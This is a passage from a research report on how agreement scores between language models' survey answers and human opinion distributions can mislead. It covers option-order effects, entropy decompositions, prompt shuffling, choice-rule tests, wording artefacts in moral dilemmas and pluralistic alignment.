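| 70%, 20%, 8%, 2% | 0.55 | 0.70 |

The first two groups have opposite opinions, but the uniform model gets the same score for both.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern across the US states in the census data. They then repeated the analysis on the polls behind OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, using the agreement scores from the original studies. Again, models generally scored higher for groups whose answers were more evenly spread.

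This offers a simpler explanation for some of the results in Santurkar and colleagues' study. Among the income, political and religious groups, base models best matched people with lower incomes, moderates, Protestants and Roman Catholics, whose answers were also the closest to uniform. People over 65 and widowed people, whom all the models represented poorly, gave the answers furthest from uniform among the age and marital-status groups. The tiny model ada may therefore have matched moderates so well simply because moderates were evenly divided.

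Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with the options in different orders and report that their results were robust. This doesn't rule out the simpler explanation, because Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same relationship with entropy before and after averaging over orders. Averaging changed how the models compared with each other much more than it changed which groups each model seemed to match.

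On the OpinionQA polls in their original order, the relationship did not hold for Llama 2 70B Chat or two Llama 3 Instruct models, which used the most pretraining compute of the models compared. The right-hand column of the table suggests why it may fail for models that concentrate on one answer. Such a model scores highest for the group that most often chooses that answer, and that group may have little internal disagreement.

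Some recent results also show models whose answers don't become uniform after averaging. In the Korean survey study described at the start of this report, GPT-6-sol always chose the same option on five of eight questions, even though the researchers randomised the order. A model that chose by position would have split its answers about evenly. Eight questions are too few to describe current models in general, and some larger evaluations, such as Didenko and colleagues', used only one order.

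Evaluators can check for this problem by scoring a uniform guess against each group. If the groups rank in nearly the same order for the model as for the uniform guess, the ranking provides little evidence about whose opinions the model reflects.

### Separating order effects from real variation

A uniform average can come from a model that always picks A or from one that picks at random in every order. The entropy of the average is the same for both, but the entropy within each order is not. If Q_o is the model's distribution in order o and Q̄ is the average distribution, then

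H(Q̄) = (1/M) Σ_o H(Q_o) + (1/M) Σ_o KL(Q_o‖Q̄)

The first term on the right is the average entropy within an order, which measures the variation an evaluator would see by repeating the same prompt. The second term measures how far the distributions for different orders are from their average. It equals the entropy of the average distribution minus the first term, and is zero when order has no effect.

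The table applies this to six invented models on the trust question. Entropies are in bits.

| Model | Score of the average | Entropy of the average | Average entropy within an order | Due to order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks A | 0.70 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Picks at random | 0.70 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Always picks "a great deal" | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Triples the first answer's weight | 0.92 | 1.47 | 1.34 | 0.13 |
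| Gives one fixed answer per order | 0.98 | 1.64 | 0 | 1.64 |
| Matches people in every order | 1.00 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 0 |

The fifth model gives the same answer every time it sees the options in a given order. It picks "a great deal" in 12 of the 24 orders, "a fair amount" in seven, "not much" in four and "not at all" in one. Its average over the orders is almost identical to people's proportions, and neither the score nor the entropy of that average would reveal that its answer to each prompt is fixed.

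Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, use the same idea to analyse the answers of 28 models to the moral dilemmas described earlier, each of which came in six forms. Their measure of question-form consistency is

consistency = 1 − (1/M) Σ_z KL(Q_z‖Q̄)

where z is one of the M = 6 forms. It equals 1 minus the last term of the decomposition, with phrasing and order both contributing to the differences. With two possible actions, that term is at most 1 bit, so consistency lies between 0 and 1. With four options the term can reach 2 bits, and an evaluator would have to divide it by 2 to keep the same range.

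The researchers report consistency together with the average entropy within a form, so readers can see why a model's average is uncertain. On dilemmas with an obvious answer, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, the smallest models had unusually uncertain averages. Three small OpenAI models, including text-ada-001, were confident within each form but changed their answers when the order or phrasing changed. Google's flan-t5-small and two small BigScience models were fairly consistent across forms but uncertain within them.

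Missing answers can affect this diagnosis by making a model look undecided. If a model gave no valid answer to a dilemma in one of the forms, Scherrer and colleagues assigned 50 percent to each action, which adds a full bit of entropy for that form.

Small samples cause a different error by making a model's answers look less varied within each form than they are. The study used five runs per form for the clear dilemmas. For a model that picks at random, the expected entropy of five answers is about 0.83 bits instead of 1. For all 30 answers together, it is about 0.98, so sampling noise alone would lower this model's consistency from 1 to about 0.86. The researchers' threshold for calling a model inconsistent was 0.6, so noise of this size is unlikely to explain their main results. With only one run per order, the entropy within each order is always zero, and the evaluator would attribute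 all variation to order.

For estimating the average distribution itself, however, using many orders is more efficient. If an evaluator draws M orders at random and runs each one n times, the variance of an answer's estimated average probability is

Var = V_order / M + V_run / (M × n)

V_order is the variance of the answer's probability between orders, and V_run is the average variance of a single run within an order. More runs per order reduce only the error from V_run. For the always-A model, 100 runs in one random order give a standard error of 43 percentage points, while one run in each of 100 random orders gives 4.3 points. In an analysis that Didenko and colleagues cite, increasing the repeats from 1 to 20 raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365. Several runs in each of a moderate number of orders would serve both purposes.

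### Shuffling prompts to add variety

Because changing the prompt can change a model's answer, varying prompts can make simulated respondents more varied. Jang and colleagues tested this by randomly choosing among four orders of the options, three phrasings of the question and three ways of presenting the persona for each prompt, which gives 36 possible combinations. Each of 100 personas still answers each question once, so the method needs no additional calls.

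The table shows the average TV from the Pew results on 100 OpinionQA questions. The last column gives the average when the model estimated the percentages directly.

| Model | Fixed prompt | Shuffled prompt | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

On a subset of 13 questions, changing only the order of the options produced 60 percent of the full improvement, and changing only the phrasing produced 56 percent. Changing both produced 99 percent, so varying the presentation of the persona added almost nothing. Random changes to spacing, punctuation and the opening words produced 13 percent.

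Despite this improvement, GPT-4o with shuffled prompts may do no better than a uniform guess, which gives every option the same probability. Uniform guesses had an average TV of about 0.35 in SimBench and in Meister and colleagues' study, although those used different questions. When a model repeats one answer too often, almost any added variety will reduce TV.

Across repeated runs of the same persona and question, the average entropy was 0.145 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms) with the fixed prompt and 0.562 with shuffled prompts. If the fixed prompt is typical of the 36 versions, about three quarters of the entropy under shuffling came from differences between prompts. Questions whose entropy rose more also tended to improve more in TV. Raising the temperature to 1.5 improved TV by a similar amount per unit of added entropy, but it added much less entropy overall.

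Jang and colleagues used three tests to see whether the added variety was more than noise. First, they compared the answers of Democratic and Republican personas on 50 questions. The two groups differed significantly on 27 questions with the fixed prompt and 33 with shuffled prompts. All personas gave the same answer on six questions with the fixed prompt, but on only two with shuffled prompts. The parties can't differ on a question that every persona answers the same way, so up to four of the six additional differences may have appeared simply because the answers varied at all.

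With shuffling, the simulated gaps between the two parties also resembled the real ones more closely. Across 25 questions, the correlation between the simulated and the Pew gaps rose from 0.573 to 0.678, and the share of gaps in the right direction rose from 64 to 76 percent. Random answers added equally to every persona would shrink all the gaps by the same proportion and leave the correlation unchanged, so these results are the strongest evidence that shuffling does more than add noise. However, the improvement in direction amounts to only three questions.

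In the last test, shuffled prompts moved the two Qwen models' combined answers closer to the percentages the models had stated. For Qwen3 8B, the TV distance from these percentages fell from 0.507 to 0.291, while the TV distance from a uniform distribution was 0.360 after shuffling. Jang and colleagues conclude that the answers moved towards the model's own description of public opinion and not towards uniformity.

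Random noise could also pass this test. Suppose a model always answers "a great deal" but correctly states people's proportions as 50, 30, 15 and 5 percent. Replacing half of its answers with random ones gives 62.5 percent for "a great deal" and 12.5 percent for each of the others. This result is closer to the stated percentages (TV of 0.20) than to a uniform distribution (TV of 0.375). A better control would add enough random answers to match the entropy of the shuffled results and then compare both sets with the Pew data.

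The method also worked less consistently on questions with only two options. On eight such questions, the TV fell from 0.177 to 0.158 for Llama, barely changed for Qwen3 and rose from 0.150 to 0.222 for Qwen2.5. Jang and colleagues do not explain why a new order or phrasing changes the top answer of a model that otherwise gives the same answer, so it is hard to predict when the added variety will resemble real disagreement among people.

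### People are sensitive to order too

People's answers also depend on how a survey presents the options. In written surveys, respondents tend to favour options near the top of a list, while in surveys read aloud they tend to favour later ones. We might therefore expect a realistic simulation of a survey to reproduce some order effects.

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested whether models respond to such changes as people do. Their nine models included versions of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. To test order effects, they used 271 pairs of Pew questions, with the options reversed in one question of each pair, and collected 50 answers to each question at temperature 1. They also tested four other known biases, such as the tendency to agree with a statement, and added to questions typing errors and scrambled letters that earlier research had found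 not to affect people's answers.

None of the models followed the human pattern for all five biases, and all of them changed their answers significantly in response to at least some spelling errors. People are less affected by a question's presentation when they are more certain of their opinion, but in seven of the nine models, certainty had no clear relationship with the size of the change.

How closely a model matched human proportions didn't predict whether its biases were human-like. Two versions of GPT-3.5 agreed with the Pew results to almost the same degree but responded very differently to changes in the questions. Llama 2 70B, however, came closest to people in both its proportions and its biases. The researchers compared the models with general trends from earlier studies and did not ask people the modified questions, so the results concern the direction of the biases more than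 their size.

Williams and colleagues found a shift of about 0.20 in two small models after reversing the scale. This is large compared with order effects in human surveys, which they describe as generally modest. The shift ranged from 0.17 to 0.23 across groups with persona prompts and from 0.13 to 0.30 for the fine-tuned OpinionGPT.

For their main results, Williams and colleagues took half of the answers with the options in one order and half with the order reversed. This balances the bias in the average but adds artificial variation. If two equal sets of answers have averages that differ by d, combining them adds d²/4 to the variance. For the persona prompts, d is about 0.21, so combining the two orders accounts for at least 0.011 of the total variance of about 0.075. Roughly a seventh of the apparent disagreement among these simulated respondents may therefore come from reversing the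 scale.

### Using the survey's order or averaging

The human proportions came from people who saw the options in the survey's own order, which is the argument for showing the model that order too. If the order affected people's answers, changing it for the model means comparing answers to slightly different questions. Scales are also easier to understand in sequence. Of the 24 possible orders of the trust question, 22 break up the sequence from "a great deal" to "not at all". A model's answers to those versions may reflect confusion that no respondent experienced.

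A fixed order also better reflects what a particular prompt produces, because nobody who uses the model receives the average over all orders. Scherrer and colleagues point out that question forms have no natural distribution to average over, so the evaluator has to choose a distribution and may reach a different conclusion with a different choice.

Even when a model sees the options in the same order as the survey's respondents, that order may shift people's answers by a few percentage points and the model's by much more. The model may then score well mainly because the position it favours happens to contain the most popular answer. Averaging over option orders removes this advantage, which is especially important when comparing models with different position biases.

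The best choice partly depends on the survey. If its designers showed the options in random order, the human proportions are already averages over orders, and the evaluator should randomise the model's options too. Randomising also makes sense for options with no natural order, such as political parties. If half the respondents saw a scale in reverse, the model should see it that way in half the runs.

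For a scale that everyone saw in one direction, the evaluator can report the score in that direction and the score averaged over both. Reversing the scale keeps it intact, and comparing the model's distributions in the two directions shows how much it depends on order. Averaged over both directions, the always-A model would give 50 percent to "a great deal" and 50 percent to "not at all". Its averaged score would be 0.55, well below the 0.70 it gets from all 24 orders. Its complete switch from one end of the scale to the other would also be easy to notice.

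## What agreement with human proportions is evidence of

Suppose an evaluator has used enough runs, balanced the option orders and found that a model's answers split 70 to 30, the same as people's. The agreement score is perfect, but the two splits may have different causes. The human split usually comes from different people holding different opinions, while the model's comes from one system giving different answers in different runs.

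When a survey asks each person only once, a 70 to 30 split could also come from every respondent choosing at random with those odds. Asking the same people again would distinguish this from stable disagreement between people, provided they don't just remember their first answer.

| Answers on two occasions | Everyone has a fixed opinion | Everyone says yes with a probability of 70% |
|---|---|---|
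| Yes both times | 70% | 49% |
| One yes and one no | 0% | 42% |
| No both times | 30% | 9% |

Independent runs of a model follow the right-hand column, while real people probably fall somewhere in between. If θ is one person's probability of saying yes and p is the average of θ over all people, the variance of a single answer has two parts:

p(1 − p) = Var(θ) + E[θ(1 − θ)]

The first part comes from differences between people and the second from each person's inconsistency. Surveying the same people twice gives an estimate of both, because the share who change their answer is 2E[θ(1 − θ)], twice the second part. If 10 percent changed their answer, the second part would be 0.05 out of a total of 0.21, so differences between people would account for about three quarters of the variance. For repeated runs of one prompt, θ never changes, so the first part is zero.

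The closest human equivalent of repeated runs is therefore one person answering the same question many times. Researchers nevertheless compare the model with a population. They can interpret its 70 percent in at least four ways: as a share of a simulated population, the model's uncertainty, the strength of its preference, or an artefact of the prompt.

### A simulated population

Pretraining pushes a base model to match how often each opinion occurs in text by many people, so each run could resemble a draw from the population. *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes treating runs as such draws as the common approach, but found that asking the model directly how people's answers vary recovered the range of moral judgments better.

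A model's answers usually vary too little between runs to match the variation among people. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) gave GPT-5-mini the same persona repeatedly and found a variance of 0.098 between its answers. Among real people, the variance that the persona could not predict was 0.808, about eight times as large.

Even with the right amount of variation, the runs would not be equivalent to people. Suppose 70 percent of people say yes to each of two closely related questions, and the same people say yes to both. If a model answers each question in a separate run, with a 70 percent chance of yes each time, both answers would be yes only 49 percent of the time, because the runs are independent. An agreement score that treats each question separately would still be perfect.

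### The model's uncertainty

A probability of 70 percent could also mean that the model is 70 percent sure. Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* that researchers use the same probabilities both to measure confidence and to estimate how people disagree, and that these uses require different tests.

If a model's probabilities express confidence, they should be calibrated, meaning that 70 percent of the answers given a probability of 70 percent should be correct. If they represent human disagreement, they should match the proportions of people who chose each answer on each question.

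A model can pass the calibration test and still match human proportions poorly. Suppose 95 percent of people say yes on half of the questions and 45 percent say yes on the rest. A model that gives yes a probability of 70 percent on every question is perfectly calibrated for predicting a random person's answer, since 70 percent of all answers are yes. But its probability is 25 percentage points away from the human proportion on every question.

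Opinion questions add the problem that no answer is correct, so the model can be uncertain only about something else, such as what a particular person would say. An even split could mean that the model correctly predicts that people are divided or that it has no information about their views. Baan and colleagues recommend using the probabilities to represent human disagreement and estimating the chance of error separately, for example with another model that predicts mistakes.

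Their argument is about text classifiers, which learn from labels that people assigned. It applies less directly to chatbots whose post-training rewarded particular answers, but there is some evidence that newer models also handle the two kinds of uncertainty differently. Dillion and colleagues found that models predicted human disagreement relatively well but estimated their own errors poorly.

### A preference of a certain strength

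In research on human choice, how often a person picks an option can indicate how strongly they prefer it. Someone who slightly prefers tea to coffee may choose tea 60 percent of the time, while someone with a strong preference almost always does. Softmax fits this idea neatly. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that sampling from softmax is equivalent to adding random noise to each logit and choosing the highest total:

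U_i = z_i + T ε_i

Here ε_i is random noise from a Gumbel distribution. The logit z_i acts as the value of the option, and the temperature T sets the amount of noise. On this interpretation, the gap between two logits is the strength of the preference. The selection probability also depends on the temperature, so the probability alone doesn't measure that strength.

#### Luce's choice rule

Softmax has the same form as a rule from the psychology of choice, Luce's choice rule. If each option i has a fixed positive strength v_i, the probability of choosing it from a set of options S is

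P(i | S) = v_i / Σ_j v_j, summed over the options in S

This rule is softmax when v_i = exp(z_i/T). It implies that removing an option leaves the ratios between the other options' probabilities unchanged, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the trust example, removing "not at all" should change the other probabilities from 80, 15 and 4 percent to 80.8, 15.2 and 4.0 percent, with "a great deal" still 5.3 times as likely as "a fair amount".

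The ratios between the remaining options' probabilities stay the same if software discards an option after the model has computed its logits, as Santurkar and colleagues did with the refusal option. But removing an option from the prompt changes the model's input, which can change all the logits, so an experiment is needed to find out whether the ratios stay the same.

Buchanan and Foster had 12 models choose between investment portfolios described by their expected return and risk. They then added a third portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than either of the original two. Adding it should not affect the choice between those two. Their index is 1 if the odds between the original portfolios stay the same and falls towards 0 as the odds change. An index of 0.5 for a single comparison means the odds changed by a factor of three.

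The average index ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-4o at 0.301 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.503. Yet all the models favoured portfolios with higher return and lower risk, and their rankings were almost always consistent. The order of their preferences was therefore much more stable than the strength of those preferences, which is a problem for agreement scores that depend on exact percentages.

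Another of their tests offered the same portfolio as both A and B. GPT-4o still chose one letter almost every time, and the other received only about 0.5 percent on average. A selection probability can therefore be close to 100 percent even when the options are identical. This is a reason for caution about results such as Yamani and colleagues' finding that models chose fairness in 99 percent of runs, although position is an unlikely explanation there because they shuffled the list.

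The problem also appears in tasks with correct answers. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that assigns a probability to each option, on tasks such as identifying what a bank customer wants. Adding an unrelated news topic to the list typically changed the odds between the correct answer and its strongest rival by a factor of about 1.2, although the topic received at most 0.1 percent of the probability. For a small Qwen language model given all the options in its prompt, one added option typically changed the odds by a factor of two to three.

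Breaking Luce's rule can be reasonable. Suppose half of commuters drive and half take a red bus, and the bus company adds an identical blue bus. Luce's rule predicts that a third will choose each option, but it is more sensible to expect half to keep driving and the rest to split between the buses. Jev behaved somewhat like this when Rajput and colleagues added a paraphrase of the wrong answer. The correct answer's probability fell only from 65.6 to 64.0 percent, whereas Luce's rule predicted about 49 percent.

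People also break the rule in less sensible ways. *Prism-1* (2026) mentions the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly inferior option changes people's choice between the others. So these violations don't prove that models have no preferences, but they do mean that a selection probability describes an option within a particular list. An evaluator who leaves out one of the survey's options may change how the model chooses among the rest.

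#### Can the choices form a ranking?

Preferences should also be transitive. If a model picks disloyalty as worse than unfairness and unfairness as worse than disrespect, it should pick disloyalty as worse than disrespect. Wasson and colleagues tested this with seven moral principles, which form 21 pairs. They presented scenarios at six levels of severity in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices for each of five models.

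| Test | Requirement | Sets that passed |
|---|---|---|
| One ranking | The model follows it at least 50% of the time on every pair | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking, firmly applied | The model follows it at least 90% of the time on every pair | 8 of 60 |
| A mixture of rankings | A group of people with consistent rankings could produce the same probabilities | 13 of 60 |

GPT-5.2 accounted for six of the eight sets that passed the strictest single-ranking test. Thirty-six sets passed the weakest test, far more than expected by chance. If the more likely choice in each pair were random, only 0.24 percent of sets would fit a ranking.

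The mixture test is especially relevant to the idea of a simulated population. Suppose 80 percent of a group judge x worse than y, and 80 percent judge y worse than z. At least 60 percent must hold both views, and if they are consistent, they also judge x worse than z. In general,

P(x over z) ≥ P(x over y) + P(y over z) − 1

A model that chose x over z only 50 percent of the time could not be reproducing the answers of any such group. Most of the sets failed the mixture test, but a failure doesn't show how far the probabilities were from passing.

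Reversing the order of the two scenarios changed the ranking, or whether a ranking existed, in 26 of 30 comparisons. But when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets, four of the five models passed both the weakest single-ranking test and the mixture test. Those four had very similar rankings, and all put physical harm first and disloyalty last, as most people in an earlier study had.

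For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. An evaluator who saw only the averages could easily conclude that these models had a stable, human-like order of moral priorities. The scenarios probably contributed to the resemblance to human priorities too, since people rated the examples of physical harm as more severe than those of disloyalty at every level.

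Averaging may also help explain why Buchanan and Foster found such consistent rankings. They combined both presentation orders before testing for consistency, while Wasson and colleagues tested each order separately. Portfolios with two numbers are also much easier to compare than moral violations.

### An artefact of the prompt

A selection probability may instead show little more than how a model responds to a particular wording. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) repeated an earlier study of two moral dilemmas. In the trolley problem, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills fewer people. In the footbridge version, saving the larger group requires pushing someone off a bridge.

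Himmelreich sent the original prompts to four OpenAI models, with 1,000 runs for each model and dilemma, then tested four wordings with 100 runs each. The original prompt named the trolley problem and included the question "Should I pull the lever?" The table shows how often the answer was yes for some of the models in the wording test.

| Dilemma and model | Original | "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No" | Full description | "Is it morally permissible?" |
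|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley, GPT-4o | 14% | 14% | 100% | 99% |
| Trolley, o3 | 86% | 94% | 94% | 97% |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Footbridge, o3-mini | 2% | 2% | 71% | 53% |
| Footbridge, o3 | 5% | 6% | 43% | 9% |

On the trolley problem, GPT-4o gave no clear answer in 69 percent of runs with the original prompt. Dropping those runs would leave 14 yeses and 17 noes, which looks like the result of a poll on a divisive question. When the prompt described the scenario in full, the model always said yes.

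Himmelreich treats the wordings as equivalent, but an action can be morally permissible without being what someone should do. That objection doesn't apply to the full description, which kept the original question and had the same effect on GPT-4o's trolley answers.

With the original prompt, GPT-4o said yes in 30 percent of 1,000 runs on March 5 and in 14 percent of 100 runs nine days later. The standard error of this difference is about 3.8 percentage points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. Himmelreich suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters or other server software, since the model version was the same. More runs on either day would not have revealed the problem, because a standard error from one session does not account for such changes.

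However, GPT-4o refused to endorse pushing someone off the bridge under all four wordings, so not every selection probability is an artefact. A probability that stays the same across wordings is much better evidence of a stable tendency than one that changes.

### Higher agreement from added noise

*Dropouts in Confidence* (Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues, 2025), which also appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, tested 32 open models on dilemmas from the Moral Machine experiment, in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. Adding random disturbances raised most models' agreement scores. If these scores measured a model's values, raising them should require changing those values.

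Their method, dropout, randomly removes some of a network's internal connections. The researchers applied it to the models' attention, which controls how much each token draws on earlier ones, while the models were answering. They measured how strongly nine factors, such as age and the number of people, influenced whom each model spared. The distance from people was

L2 = √( Σ_s (human effect of factor s − model effect of factor s)² )

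With 10 percent dropout, the distance fell for 24 models, rose for seven and did not change for one. Llama 3 70B came closest to people, and its distance fell from 0.686 to 0.522. Kwon and colleagues conclude that reducing models' overconfidence brings their decisions closer to human preferences.

Noise could produce such an improvement without any change in values. Suppose age has an effect of 0.4 on people's choices and 0.8 on a model's. Replacing half of the model's choices with coin flips would reduce the effect of age to 0.4, exactly matching people's, but the other half would still follow the same priorities as before.

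But this can't explain all the results, because coin flips move an effect towards zero but cannot reverse it. Qwen3-8B favoured saving fewer people without dropout and more people with it.

With dropout, the average entropy within a scenario hardly changed, while the part of the entropy due to differences between scenarios increased. This also suggests that dropout did more than make each choice random. It may have weakened position bias. If a model picks "Case 1" too often whatever the scenario, making it respond more to the content would make its choices vary more between scenarios.

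The study therefore doesn't establish whether the change was in the models' values or only in how consistently the models applied them, and the answer may differ between models. Replacing some of the original answers with coin flips would show how much of the improvement can come from noise alone. Kwon and colleagues warn that dropout reduced agreement on some factors, and argue that a model should ideally learn uncertainty about moral questions from its training data.

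### Whether a model should match people's proportions

Even a model that reproduced human proportions perfectly would not necessarily be a good adviser. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways in which a model could reflect a variety of views:

- *Distributional pluralism*: the model is as likely to give each answer as a chosen population is.
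- *Overton pluralism*: the model presents all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable.
- *Steerable pluralism*: the model can answer faithfully from a particular perspective when asked.

Agreement scores mainly measure distributional pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues consider it crucial for simulating populations and testing surveys. They recommend comparing whole distributions because average answers hide disagreement within groups. Variety may also matter in ordinary use, because if millions of people consult a model that always gives the same answer, their opinions could become more alike.

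If people split 70 to 30 against lending money to a relative, a model that matched this split would advise three in ten users who asked, chosen at random, to lend the money and the rest not to. Users would not learn that opinion was divided, and those advised to lend would have no special reason to follow the advice.

An adviser could instead give the answer it considers best supported, or explain both views. Sorensen and colleagues recommend Overton pluralism for many kinds of advice and acknowledge that randomness is undesirable when a model's behaviour must be tightly controlled. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier argument that alignment research should move from distributional to Overton pluralism. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports the view that ordinary alignment methods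 are compatible with Overton pluralism because longer answers typically include a few perspectives.

Presenting several views requires someone to decide which are reasonable, and giving a poorly supported view equal space can mislead users. It also doesn't help when a model has to take a single action. Doing the same thing every time is at least predictable in that case, and Wasson and colleagues suggest that applying one ranking consistently may be the right aim in high-stakes settings governed by protocol.

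Matching a distribution also requires choosing a population. For a model used around the world, it is unclear whether that should be its users, the residents of one country or everyone. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) treats whose judgments define success and how a model should respond to disagreement as separate questions. An agreement score depends on an answer to both. A chatbot that always gives the majority's answer scores poorly on a divisive question, but this is a failure only if the chatbot was supposed to reproduce the split in opinion.

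### From survey answers to actions

Many people who care about a model's survey answers want to know how it will behave. To test how survey answers relate to behavior, Shen and colleagues used GPT-4-turbo to write everyday scenarios for questions from the World Values Survey, each with two possible actions that expressed opposing values. In one scenario, for a question about the importance of family, a person's spouse wanted to bring their elderly parents into the couple's home. The person could agree or suggest a nearby assisted living facility.

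The researchers added up each model's probabilities for the survey answers at either end of the scale. They then asked the model to rate the two actions separately and calculated the correlation between the probabilities and the ratings. In most cases it was only 0.1 to 0.3. Even at 0.3, the survey answers account for about 9 percent of the variation in the ratings. For a few models, such as Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, the correlation reached about 0.4 when the researchers used generated text. Some smaller models had no significant correlation or a negative one.

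The scenarios may partly explain these weak results. Someone who values family highly could reasonably think assisted living would be better for their parents, so a low rating for taking them in doesn't necessarily contradict the survey answer. GPT-4 checked the scenarios for relevance, but the researchers did not examine all of them by hand. The study also reports no such correlation for people, whose stated values may predict their ratings imperfectly too.

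The ratings show which behavior a model approves of in a hypothetical person, which may differ from what it would do as an agent with access to someone's email or bank account. A close match with public opinion on a survey question is therefore weak evidence of how a model will act until someone has tested its actions directly. The models are also old, so the correlations could be different for current systems.
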